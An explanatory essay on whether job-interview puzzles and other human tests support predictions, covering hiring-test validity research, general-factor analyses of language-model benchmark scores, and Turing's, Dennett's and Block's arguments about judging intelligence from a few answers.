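# Interview Puzzles and Other Human Tests Applied to AI Systems

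## How job interviews and other tests of people support a prediction

Employers, universities and licensing boards test people to predict how they will perform later, usually on tasks the test does not include. The puzzle question in a job interview is an extreme form of this practice because nobody at the company needs the answer. For example, an interviewer asks a candidate for an office job how many golf balls fit in a plane. The candidate estimates the volume of the cabin, divides it by the volume of a ball, and lowers the result to allow for seats and gaps. The interviewer uses the candidate's reasoning to judge how they would handle the job.

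The interviewer reaches that conclusion in two steps, first inferring an ability from the answer, such as reasoning well with incomplete information. The interviewer then infers from that ability that the candidate will do good work on problems unrelated to golf balls. Either step can fail without the other. A candidate who read the question on a website the night before can recite a good answer without doing any reasoning. Another may reason well about volumes but still do badly at a job that depends mostly on patience with customers.

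AI systems now take the same kinds of test. Most of these systems are language models, which developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Language models take coding interviews, licensing exams, personality questionnaires and even a hiring test that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives its own applicants. Researchers also compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. People often interpret the resulting scores as they would a person's. Whether this is justified depends on what makes that interpretation sound for people. Psychologists have checked this most thoroughly in hiring, because employers eventually find out how well the people they hired do the job.

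### The basic terms

Psychologists call the ability or trait that a test is meant to measure a *construct*. Testers cannot observe a construct directly, so they infer it from answers. *Construct validity* is how well a test measures the construct its makers say it measures. *Predictive validity* is how well test scores forecast a later outcome, such as performance at work. Researchers usually report predictive validity as a correlation between 0 (no relation) and 1 (perfect prediction).

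Tests differ in how much the tester must infer from the results. A *work sample* is a piece of the job itself, such as fixing a bug for a programmer or typing a letter for a typist. A *contrived question* does not resemble the task the tester wants to predict. The golf ball question is contrived for nearly every job.

*Reliability* is the degree to which the same candidate would get a similar score on another day, from another interviewer, or on another set of similar questions. It limits how well a test can predict an outcome, because the part of a score that comes from luck has no predictive value. In standard test theory, the correlation between a test and any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability. If a single puzzle has a reliability of 0.20 (an invented but not unreasonable figure for one question), the maximum correlation is about 0.45. Adding together the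 scores on ten such puzzles raises the reliability to about 0.71 and the maximum correlation to about 0.85. An interviewer who asks only one riddle therefore loses most of the predictive value riddles could offer, even if riddles measure exactly the right thing.

### What a validity correlation means

A test has a validity of 0.30 if its scores correlate with job performance at r = 0.30. A candidate who scores one standard deviation above average on such a test beats about 84% of the group, but the best forecast of that candidate's job performance is only 0.30 standard deviations above average, less than a third of the lead on the test.

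Actual performance also varies around that forecast, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), or about 0.95 for r = 0.30. For untested candidates it would be 1.00, so the test hardly narrows the range of likely performance. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, this strong candidate has about a 62% chance of performing above average at work, compared with 50% for an untested candidate. At r = 0.42 the chance is about 68%.

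If an employer compares two random candidates and hires the one with the higher score, that person will be the better worker about 60% of the time when the correlation between scores and job performance is r = 0.30, and about 64% of the time when it is r = 0.42.

Tests with correlations this small are a poor way to judge any one person, but they can still help employers who hire many people by raising the average performance of those hired. If an employer hires the top tenth of a large pool on a test with r = 0.30, their job performance will average about half a standard deviation above the pool's. With r = 0.42, the gain is nearly three quarters of a standard deviation.

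### How well hiring tests predict

For two decades the standard validity figures came from the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, whose 1998 summary covered 19 ways of choosing staff. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021; printed in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* in 2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues re-examined the meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many earlier studies) behind such figures. They concluded that researchers had overstated most of the figures, typically by 0.10 to 0.20. They acknowledged that they had also used the faulty methods in their own research and taught them to their students.

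The table gives the old and revised figures for five common methods. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers by the same rules. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer chooses the questions during the interview. The fourth column applies the calculation above to the revised figures. Because a method works better in some workplaces than in others, the last column gives the validity it should exceed in roughly nine settings out of ten.

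| Method | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues | Chance that a candidate one standard deviation above average on the test is above average at work | Validity exceeded in about 9 settings of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 68% | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 67% | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 64% | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 63% | 0.13 |
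| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 58% | −0.01 |

Structured interviews have more than twice the validity of unstructured ones, even though both are conversations between the same sorts of people about the same jobs. Much of an interview's value therefore seems to come from how the interviewer asks questions and scores the answers. A puzzle such as the golf-ball question, if the interviewer asks it on a whim and scores it by gut feeling, has the weaknesses of an unstructured interview whatever its content.

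Contrived questions can predict how well people do real work, so being contrived does not by itself disqualify a question. Cognitive ability tests, which use word problems, arithmetic and shapes, hardly resemble the job, but they predict performance about as well as work samples, which resemble it as closely as a test can. This is partly because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold.

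It is harder to say what an interview measures than how well it predicts job performance. One natural guess is general intelligence. *Revisiting Interview–Cognitive Ability Relationships* (Berry, Sackett and Landers, 2007) found a weaker link between interview ratings and cognitive test scores than earlier meta-analyses had. One reason was that it excluded samples in which the interviewers might have had access to candidates' test scores. Knowing a score can influence an interviewer's rating and so inflate the link. A weaker link means that an interview can add information to a cognitive test. It also means that interviews predict performance partly through something other than what cognitive tests measure, and the correlation with job performance doesn't identify what that is.

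### The dispute over range restriction

The revised figures are not settled because researchers disagree about a statistical correction. The same problem affects the best-known claim about puzzles.

An employer sees the job performance only of the people it hired. If a firm hires the top half of its applicants on a test, the spread of scores among staff is 60% of the spread among applicants. This narrower spread lowers the correlation between scores and performance, so a test with a validity of 0.30 among all applicants would show a correlation of about 0.19 among staff. Researchers call this *range restriction*. When it has happened, it is right to correct the correlation upward.

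Most studies of hiring tests, though, are *concurrent*, meaning that researchers give the test to people who already have the job and were hired by another method, such as an interview. Hiring by that method narrows the range of test scores only to the extent that the two methods are correlated. The highest correlations that Sackett and colleagues could find between common selection methods were around 0.50. Even at that level, and with only three in ten applicants hired, the spread of test scores among employees is 0.90 of the spread among applicants, so the correction should raise a test's validity by only about a tenth. Earlier meta-analysts had often taken a large correction from the few studies that followed applicants and applied it to every study. In one European meta-analysis of ability tests, 78% of the studies used current employees, and the corrections together raised the average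 validity from 0.29 to 0.62.

The old figure of 0.51 for cognitive ability shows how much depends on this. It comes from Hunter's 1983 analysis of an aptitude test that the US Employment Service had tried out in hundreds of workplaces. In jobs of medium complexity, test scores correlated 0.28 with supervisors' ratings. Supervisors disagree about the same worker, so Hunter corrected for the unreliability of the ratings by dividing by √0.60, which gives 0.36. That correction is fairly uncontroversial, since employers care about the work, not one supervisor's opinion of it. Hunter then raised the result by 42% to correct for range restriction and reached 0.51. This assumed that the spread of scores among staff was two thirds of the spread among applicants. Sackett and colleagues calculated that this could only happen if employers had chosen their staff by something that correlated 0.80 or more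 with the aptitude test. In a later batch of 264 similar studies, the spread among staff was 0.94 of the full spread, which is almost no restriction.

(Not every drop in the table has this cause. For work samples, Sackett and colleagues swapped a narrative review from 1974 for a meta-analysis of 54 newer studies, all but one of them concurrent.)

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, disputed the advice to leave concurrent studies uncorrected. Critics have also pointed out that most of the new figures are essentially the old ones without the correction for range restriction, and that combining simple and complex jobs lowers the estimate for cognitive ability. Sackett and colleagues accept that an uncorrected figure is too low wherever some restriction occurred, but they prefer a small underestimate to a large overestimate. When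 they assume the greatest average restriction they consider plausible and make a less generous assumption about supervisors' ratings, their estimate rises from 0.31 to 0.36 for cognitive ability and from 0.42 to 0.48 for structured interviews.

The two sides disagree largely about how closely the methods used to hire those employees resembled the test that researchers gave them later. Most of the records that would settle this are missing. The answer matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether to buy an ability test or train interviewers. It matters less for judging one candidate, because neither estimate justifies much confidence about a particular person. With a correlation of 0.31, someone one standard deviation above average on the test has a 63% chance of being above average at work, and with a correlation of 0.51 the chance is 72%.

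### What is known about puzzles

Sackett and colleagues did not include puzzle interviews in their review. In *Dark Motives and Elective Use of Brainteaser Interview Questions*, Highhouse, Nye and Zhang (2018) wrote that there is "little empirical research on the topic". They trace the practice to 1921, when the inventor Thomas Edison asked people who had answered a job advertisement questions such as whether Australia is larger than Greenland. The *New York Times* ran 23 articles about the questions in a single month. The psychologist E. L. Thorndike told the paper that knowing such scattered information meant almost nothing.

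Later puzzles relied less on general knowledge. WMUK (2003), a public radio station in Michigan, broadcast one that a director of staffing at Microsoft said he used. A bowl holds 200 fish, of which 99% are guppies. How many guppies must you remove so that 98% of the remaining fish are guppies? The answer is 100, because the two fish that are not guppies make up 2% of the bowl only when it holds 100 fish. Most people's first guess is far smaller, so the question seems to separate those who stop to do the calculation from those who don't. It is therefore plausible that the puzzle measures something, but most interview puzzles have had little support beyond that kind of plausibility.

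Chris Wright, a psychologist at San Francisco State University, said in the university's summary of his research, *Companies should use caution when using unpopular puzzle interviews* (2012), that some employers had turned to puzzles because candidates arrived with rehearsed answers to the usual questions. He added that by then candidates could rehearse the puzzles too. He also said that interviewers wanted to gauge the candidate's thought process and weren't really looking for a right answer. That is a reasonable aim, but it makes scoring less reliable, because two interviewers can agree that 100 guppies is correct far more easily than they can agree on how creative a wrong answer was.

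The most famous evidence against puzzles is a remark by Laszlo Bock, then Google's head of human resources, who told the *New York Times* in June 2013 that brainteasers were "a complete waste of time". ABC News' *Google Skips 'Waste of Time' Brainteaser Interview Questions* (2013) gives his examples, golf balls in an airplane and gas stations in Manhattan, and quotes him as saying "They don't predict anything." In the longer version in NBC Chicago's *Your Goofy Job Interview Questions are a Waste of Time*, Bock added that structured behavioural interviews, in which every candidate describes how they handled past situations, work well.

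Bock was in a position to know, and the second half of his remark agrees with the academic research. But it is an executive's statement in a newspaper interview. The press accounts give no sample size, correlation or description of what Google counted as good performance, and Google does not appear to have published the data. The remark has still come to be treated as a finding. In a 2024 advice column, the organisational psychologist Rob Yeung wrote that "employer data" suggests such questions do not reliably measure job-related skills, and then quoted Bock.

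Google could compare puzzle answers with job performance only for people it had hired, and if interviewers took the puzzles seriously, those people had mostly answered well. This range restriction can hide a real correlation. If Google had hired the top 5% of its applicants on puzzles alone, a true validity of 0.30 would have appeared among its staff as about 0.12, which a company could easily mistake for no correlation. The real distortion was surely smaller, since Google also judged applicants on much else. Range restriction would also have affected the structured interviews, which Bock says did well. His statement is therefore decent evidence that puzzles were worse than structured interviews at one unusually selective firm, but weak evidence that puzzles measure nothing. Google also did not give up difficult questions altogether. Fortune (2022) described the 2013 change as a scaling back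 and reported that Google employees were still complaining to each other online about needlessly hard questions.

Highhouse and colleagues studied who is inclined to ask brainteasers in job interviews. They first had 100 online workers rate 49 interview questions from 1 to 5 for how much each would throw them off balance. Brainteasers averaged 3.76, traditional questions ("Are you a good listener?") 1.91 and behavioural questions ("Tell me about a time when you failed") 1.82. Then 736 working adults judged which questions they would use in an interview. Those who scored higher on narcissism and sadism were more inclined to use the brainteasers, after the researchers controlled for sex and interviewing experience. The pattern held in a second sample, which PsyPost's *Narcissism and sadism predict likelihood of using ‘brainteaser’ questions* (2019) describes as 496 adults who had made a final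 hiring decision. In that sample, a weaker habit of taking the other person's perspective accounted for part of the link.

The result doesn't show whether brainteasers predict job performance, because no applicant in these studies answered one and then went to work. People often cite it as evidence against the questions, but a callous interviewer may still ask a useful question. Highhouse said in Medical Xpress (2018) that brainteasers provide "little information about the suitability of the job applicant", which may well be true, but the study didn't test it. The list of brainteasers was also very mixed. It included the angle between the hands of a clock at 11:50, which has a correct answer that a candidate can work out, and requests to sing a favourite song or pick two celebrities as parents, so a finding about the whole list may not apply to the clock question.

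Research on how applicants react has the same limitation. Wright, Sablynski and colleagues (2012), in *Why Are Manhole Covers Round?*, showed 360 participants a video of either a puzzle interview or a behavioural one. Participants rated the puzzle interview lower on several measures, for all four jobs tested, but thought the applicant performed better in it. Wright guessed that they were impressed to see someone stay poised and give half-decent answers to such strange questions. If interviewers react in the same way, puzzles may make candidates look better, which is a problem when only some candidates are given them.

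Very few researchers have asked directly what puzzles measure. *Puzzle interviews* (Sablynski and Wright, 2006) was a conference talk on convergent validity, the extent to which a test agrees with other measures of the same construct. Honer, Wright and Sablynski (2007) then published an article, also titled *Puzzle interviews*, in a small journal, with a subtitle asking what such interviews are and what they measure. Five years after that, Wright was still asking, in the university's summary, "do these puzzles actually measure anything?" Wright thought that people believe the questions measure something broad like intelligence, and that better tools for measuring intelligence probably exist.

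Newer evidence comes from programming. *How Does Cognitive Capability and Personality Influence Problem Solving* (2025) — *How Does Cognitive Capability and Personality Influence Problem Solving* (2025)

In one study, 80 people, half of them software practitioners and half students, took a three-minute test of grammatical reasoning and then attempted nine interview-style problems. People who reasoned more accurately on the short test also solved more of the problems. This supports inferring ability from answers, since two quite different tasks seem to draw on something in common. But the study compared one test with another and did not measure anyone's performance at work. The students also did better than the practitioners on both the coding and the logic problems, perhaps because they had practiced exam-like questions more recently. If so, interview problems partly measure recent practice,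 which fades and which an employer has little reason to pay for.

The only direct evidence on whether interview puzzles predict job performance is one executive's unpublished numbers. There is indirect evidence that they might, since cognitive ability tests are also contrived and modestly predict job performance. The indirect evidence that puzzles work badly is probably stronger. Interviewers tend to ask only one or two, score them by impression, and give them to candidates who may have seen them before, each of which would weaken any test.

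### Facts about tests and facts about people

Every correlation in this section describes a population as well as a test. A validity of 0.31 for cognitive ability tests means that among people who apply for jobs and get them, those with higher scores tend to do somewhat better work. An employer can apply that finding to the next applicant because he or she resembles the earlier ones in the relevant ways. The new applicant has the same kind of memory, learned to read and count in roughly the same way, and will have much the same abilities next month. Interviewers never check these similarities, and they don't need to when the candidates are human.

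Some of this reasoning would apply to anything that can take a test. An unreliable score predicts poorly no matter who or what produced it, and the arithmetic that converts a correlation into a chance of success doesn't depend on psychology. The rest of the reasoning, where it holds, depends on facts about people. Anyone who wants to interpret a language model's answer to the golf-ball question as they would a job candidate's first needs to know which parts those are.

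## Whether abilities go together in people and in AI models

An interviewer can learn something about a candidate for an office job from the golf-ball question because people who reason well about one thing tend to reason well about others. If human skills were unrelated, someone good at estimating cabin volumes would be no more likely than anyone else to write a clear letter, and the interviewer would learn only how well the candidate answers contrived questions.

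### The positive manifold

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's standing in school subjects with their ability to tell musical pitches apart. He found the positive manifold, with every pair of measures correlating positively. The table gives the correlations among four of his six measures. Its last row is explained below.

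| | Classics | English | Mathematics | Pitch discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.78 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch discrimination | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Loading on the general factor | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

If a child scores one standard deviation above average in mathematics, the best forecast from that score alone is 0.64 standard deviations above average in English and 0.45 above average in telling pitches apart. If scores follow a bell curve, the child has about an 80% chance of beating the average in English and a 69% chance with pitches.

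For some pairs of tests, a person's score on one is a much weaker guide to their score on the other. In a Scottish sample that took an 11-part adult intelligence test, vocabulary correlated 0.72 with general information, but repeating digits correlated only 0.14 with assembling puzzles. Someone one standard deviation above average at repeating digits has only about a 56% chance of being above average at the puzzles.

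Spearman's explanation was that all mental work draws on a single general ability, which he called *g*, along with skills specific to each test. Researchers look for such an ability with *factor analysis*, which searches for a few unobserved variables, called factors, that could reproduce the correlations between tests. A test's *loading* is its correlation with a factor. If two tests have only the general factor in common, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings on it. For English and mathematics, the product is 0.60 and the actual correlation is 0.64. For mathematics and pitch, the product is 0.50 and the actual correlation is 0.45.

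One factor reproduces Spearman's small table fairly well but does worse on larger ones. The psychologist Cyril Burt collected more data and found that some pairs of tests correlated much more strongly than a single factor could explain. Later researchers added narrower factors, such as verbal or quantitative ability. The general factor accounts for 63% of the variation in scores on Spearman's six measures and typically 40 to 50% on modern sets of tests, calculated as the average of the squared loadings.

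Spearman argued that if every mental test draws on the general factor, a tester can use almost any content, provided the test has a high loading on that factor. He called this the "indifference of the indicator". Repeating digits backwards has a clearly higher loading than repeating the same digits forwards, apparently because reversing them takes more mental work. On this view, an interviewer could replace the golf ball question with the gas station question without making the test worse.

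The principle works better for long tests than for single questions. Tests' loadings on the general factor, meaning their correlations with it, average about 0.60. If a puzzle and a work task both had that loading and shared nothing else, they would correlate 0.36, and the unreliability of a single question would lower that further. In a long set of tests, the skills specific to each test largely average out. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites research in which general factors from independently built sets of tests correlated above 0.95.

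### Why human abilities might go together

Psychologists agree that abilities go together in people but disagree about why. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy. Others have attributed it to the speed or efficiency of the nervous system, or to a particular brain network. On any of these accounts, people with more of the common resource tend to do better at all mental tasks.

Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary of Spearman, showed that the correlations between test scores don't require a common resource. In his model, the mind consists of many small, independent units, and each test draws on a sample of them. If there are 100 units and each test uses a random 50, two tests will share about 25 units and their scores will correlate about 0.50, even though no general ability exists. Process overlap theory is a similar modern account in which different tests require some of the same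 mental processes, such as holding information in mind.

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed *mutualism* in 2006. In their model, abilities start out unrelated, but growth in one then increases growth in the others. For example, a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, and people learn new words by reading. In a simplified version with two abilities, each ends up at its own natural limit plus a fraction *m* of the other's level. If the two limits are unrelated and vary equally across people, the abilities' final levels correlate at 2*m*/(1 + *m*²), which is 0.47 when *m* = 0.25.

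All of these mechanisms can produce correlations of about the size found in people, so the correlations alone can't show which is right. Employers can ignore this dispute because job applicants are alike in the relevant ways, but it matters when testing a language model. If human abilities correlate because of some property of nerve cells, we can't infer anything from that about a system without nerve cells. If they correlate because skills support each other as a child grows up, a tester would need to know whether training on text has a similar effect. If they correlate because different tests require some of the same processes, the tests may not overlap for a model that reaches its answers by other processes. The correlations in people therefore give little reason to expect similar ones in models, and researchers have to test many models on many tasks to find out whether they exist.

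### Factor analyses of language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors (comprehension, reasoning and predicting text) together explained 82% of the variance. The statistical fit was poor, as one would expect with 29 models.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, compared with the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of people. Better measurement explains some of the difference. Models don't get tired, so they can answer thousands of questions. The typical test in the study had a reliability of 0.97, while Ilić and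 Gignac put the reliability of human subtests in practice at 0.75 to 0.80. Correcting both averages for unreliability narrows the gap, giving roughly 0.75 for models and 0.61 for people.

The two studies disagree less than their factor counts suggest. Burnell's three factors correlated with each other at 0.22 to 0.51, so a general factor could underlie all three. Zhu (2026) points out in *One Capability or Many* that the count also depends on the statistical rule for when to stop adding factors.

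In 2025 the research group Epoch AI ran a similar analysis on newer and harder benchmarks, including advanced mathematics and software engineering. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single component captured about half the variance in scores. The group also publishes an index that combines 41 benchmarks into one capability scale.

Several studies from 2026 found a dominant factor in other samples. Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* used 19 difficult language and reasoning tasks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* used ten common benchmarks, and *AGC-Bench* used creative tasks such as storytelling. Krakauer used five well-known benchmarks, and Zhu used a July 2026 leaderboard that included tests meant to resemble paid professional work.

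| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% (three factors together) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variance the tests share |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 groups of creative tasks | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
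| Zhu | 96, counting some models at several settings | 12 | 79% |

These percentages are only roughly comparable. Kearns's figure excludes the variance specific to each test, which makes it higher. Small sets of tests also tend to give higher figures. If every pair of tests correlates 0.50, the leading component accounts for 60% of the variance with five tests but 52% with 25. Krakauer's 90% and Epoch AI's one half therefore differ less than they appear to.

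Still, models that do well on one kind of test clearly tend to do well on others, and this pattern, called a positive manifold, seems to be stronger in models than in people. Earlier AI systems gave little reason to expect this. AlphaGo, for example, played Go better than any person but could do nothing else.

### What the general factor in models could be

If children aged 4 to 16 took a vocabulary test and a running test, their scores would correlate strongly because older children do better at both. The correlation would shrink if all the children were ten. Release date inflates correlations between language models' scores in the same way. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that a sample of models from 2019 to 2025 will produce high correlations between almost any tests.

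Krakauer's figures show how much correlation between benchmarks release date alone could produce. Release date accounted for 47% of the variance on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 72% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. If these time trends were all the two benchmarks had in common, their scores would correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58. After Krakauer removed the trends, the scores still correlated at 0.47, and the share of variance explained by the leading component across all five benchmarks fell from 90% to 77%.

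When Zhu made the same adjustment on a newer sample, the first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The sample had only 96 configurations, so the drop is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

A model's score on the general factor is also related to its size, which researchers usually measure in parameters, the numbers set during training. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated 0.54 with parameter count, with the steepest gains below about 10 billion parameters. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such studies is mostly a proxy for size. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between Kearns's tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about the average correlation between mental tests in people.

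I would not treat size and date as errors to remove, in any case.

Later and larger models really are better at most things, as Zhu also stresses. The adjustments matter when someone compares two models of similar size and age, because the part of the correlation that comes from size and age doesn't help tell them apart.

Scores on different benchmarks could also be positively correlated because developers share priorities. Epoch AI contrasts two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but customers want all of them, so every serious developer works on all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

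Epoch AI's second component captures some of the variation left after the general component. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but weaker at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The component was only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's known focus on coding and is slight evidence that progress in one area doesn't automatically carry over to the rest.

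Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, found a similar split among more than 4,000 open models. After separating out the general factor, they found that training that made models better at following instructions tended to go with worse results on a test of loosely structured reasoning. The creative tasks in *AGC-Bench* also still shared a common factor after a control for skill at unfamiliar problems. A single all-purpose ability would not predict this, although an imperfect control could produce the same result. The evidence leans towards a mixture, in which some improvements spread across many tasks and developers have to work on others task by task.

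Another concern is that many entries on public leaderboards are lightly altered copies of a few base models. Sampling them is like studying human intelligence by recruiting thousands of people from a handful of families. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and discarded 85% of them for this and related reasons.

### Comparing models with each other and with people

Positive correlations among models' test scores don't justify interpreting a model's score the way we would interpret a person's. Correlations depend on how the models compare with each other, not on how well they do overall. If every model's arithmetic score fell by ten points, no correlation would change.

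In Ilić and Gignac's data from early 2024, models that scored higher on a high-school US history test also tended to score higher on grade-school word problems (a correlation of 0.67). But the average score was 65% in history and 18% on the word problems, partly because the history questions were multiple choice. Even so, an employer who saw a candidate handle difficult history passages would expect competent arithmetic, and for those models the expectation would usually have been wrong. Newer models have closed this gap by getting better at arithmetic, which the correlation did not guarantee.

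The manifold also covers only tasks that someone has turned into benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac had no tests of spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, which are all standard in human intelligence testing. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that psychologists needed decades to build sets of tests broad enough to cover most of human intelligence, and that AI systems may need a different range of tests.

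Test labels can also mislead readers about which scores go together. The weakest correlation in Ilić and Gignac's table, 0.35, was between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics test, while US history correlated 0.82 with a test of everyday common sense. A reader who saw only the labels would have expected the mathematics sets to correlate more strongly. The likely reason they didn't is that models averaged only 31% and 33% on them, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

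One could reply that a buyer doesn't need to know why scores correlate. If a general index predicts which models will do better on a new task, it has predictive validity, whatever causes the correlation. Psychologists have used *g* in this way for a century without agreeing on what it is.

Zhu's results are the best support for the reply. For each of four benchmarks meant to resemble professional work, Zhu predicted models' scores from their average on the other eleven benchmarks. The average explained 77% of the variance in scores among models that weren't used to fit the prediction formula. That is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.88, compared with 0.31 between cognitive ability tests and job performance in people. The comparison is biased in the models' favor, because Zhu predicted one benchmark from others on the same leaderboard, including the other three work-like ones, and nobody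 measured how the models did at a job.

The reply is sound for coarse choices, such as avoiding a model from the bottom half of a ranking, but weaker for choices among the top models, where buyers usually look. When Hardy and colleagues re-ranked their models by the general factor, about 90% of those in the top 1% stayed in the top 10%, but only one stayed in the top 1%. In Zhu's data, release date and size explained 46% of the variance on the work-like benchmarks without any test scores, but they don't help a buyer choose between two models of similar size released in the same month.

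## The argument for judging a mind by a few questions

Correlations between test scores come from comparing many people or models. An examiner with a single candidate can defend a short test differently, by arguing that some questions are nearly impossible to answer well without understanding the subject. If so, a few good answers would show understanding, whoever or whatever gave them. Philosophers have debated this argument since 1950, often by imagining machines that would pass such a test without understanding anything.

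### Turing's oral examination

The best-known defence comes from the English mathematician Alan Turing, whose paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) proposed an imitation game, now called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

The interrogator may ask about anything. In Turing's sample exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the respondent declines, saying it never could write poetry. The respondent then takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and gives 105,621, which is too low by 100. Next, it finds the rook move that gives checkmate in a small chess problem. Turing doesn't say whether a person or a machine is answering. The wrong sum doesn't show that it's a person, because he expected programmers to build in arithmetic mistakes so that a machine's accuracy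 wouldn't give it away.

The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that examiners already play the imitation game, without the human competitor, in the *viva voce*, an oral exam that shows whether a student really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

In his example, the candidate has written a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the candidate answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the candidate objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick, Dickens's cheerful old gentleman, would not mind the comparison. The candidate replies that "a winter's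 day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

This takes only a few questions but would be very hard to prepare for. The examiner makes up each question in response to the last answer, and a good reply has to combine knowledge of metre, Dickens and the associations of the seasons. A student who had only memorised the poem would be lost by the second question. Turing thought the same would be true of a machine that only played back a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

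### Quick probes

In *Can Machines Think?* (1985, reprinted in 2004), the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the assumption behind this kind of exam the "quick-probe assumption". It holds that nothing could win the imitation game without also being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things. If that is true, a judge can check a few of them and take the rest for granted.

Dennett illustrated the idea with a quick test for great cities. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat *quenelles de brochet à la Nantua* (pike dumplings in crayfish sauce) for lunch. These are only signs of greatness, but a place with enough people, money and variety to offer them all on an ordinary day will almost certainly have good libraries, theatres and universities as well, so the visitor doesn't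 need to inspect those.

The test stops working once a town sets out to pass it. Dennett imagined the chamber of commerce of Great Falls, Montana, hiring some musicians, a few basketball players and a cook, and renting a cheap Rembrandt. The town would pass and still lack nearly everything the test was supposed to indicate. The items on the list were good evidence only when cities acquired them as a by-product of being large and rich.

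Some builders of conversation programs have done what Great Falls did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes a 1991 trial in which a program called PC Therapist fooled half the judges. In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman fooled a third. Its makers had presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse odd English and gaps in knowledge. The trials were small, and neither program could do much besides chat.

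Dennett did not think the imitation game itself was this easy to cheat. According to *Turing Tests* (Firschein, 1986), a summary of the essay for an AI mailing list, he concluded that the unrestricted test is strong if the judge uses it well, but that people keep proposing weakened versions. A judge in the unrestricted test can ask about anything, and preparing a machine for every possible question may be no easier than giving it the ability being tested. The city test had only a few items, and the town knew them in advance.

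The result of the test therefore depends a lot on the judge. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) discusses Dennett's 2023 distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". It also notes that language models usually take the viva voce form of the test, without a human competitor. Someone who chats with a model and finds it convincing has given it the friendly version, which is closer to the PC Therapist trial than to Turing's exam on the sonnet.

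### A machine that looks up its replies

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that even a perfect performance in an unrestricted test would not prove intelligence. He asks the reader to imagine a team of programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour. The programmers keep only those in which the second person's replies are sensible, and store them on tape.

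When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the interrogator answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine would pass any test of up to an hour, including the viva on the sonnet, because the remark about Mr Pickwick is somewhere on the tape with a good reply after it. Yet Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking before the conversation began.

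Block argues that our ordinary idea of intelligence already depends partly on how someone produces the answers. This is his reply to the possible objection that people normally judge intelligence by what someone can do, so he has changed the meaning of "intelligent". His example is Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies the first grandmaster's move in the game against the second, then copies the second's reply in the game against the first, and so on. Anyone who learns of this method stops treating the games as evidence that Jones is good at chess.

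Block's argument rules out only some ways of producing answers, and the stored list is his clear case. He does not require a machine to work as people do, and thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that Martians are intelligent merely because their minds process information differently. He also accepts that a machine's intelligence can be its own rather than its makers', as it would be if engineers built it with general methods of learning and solving problems.

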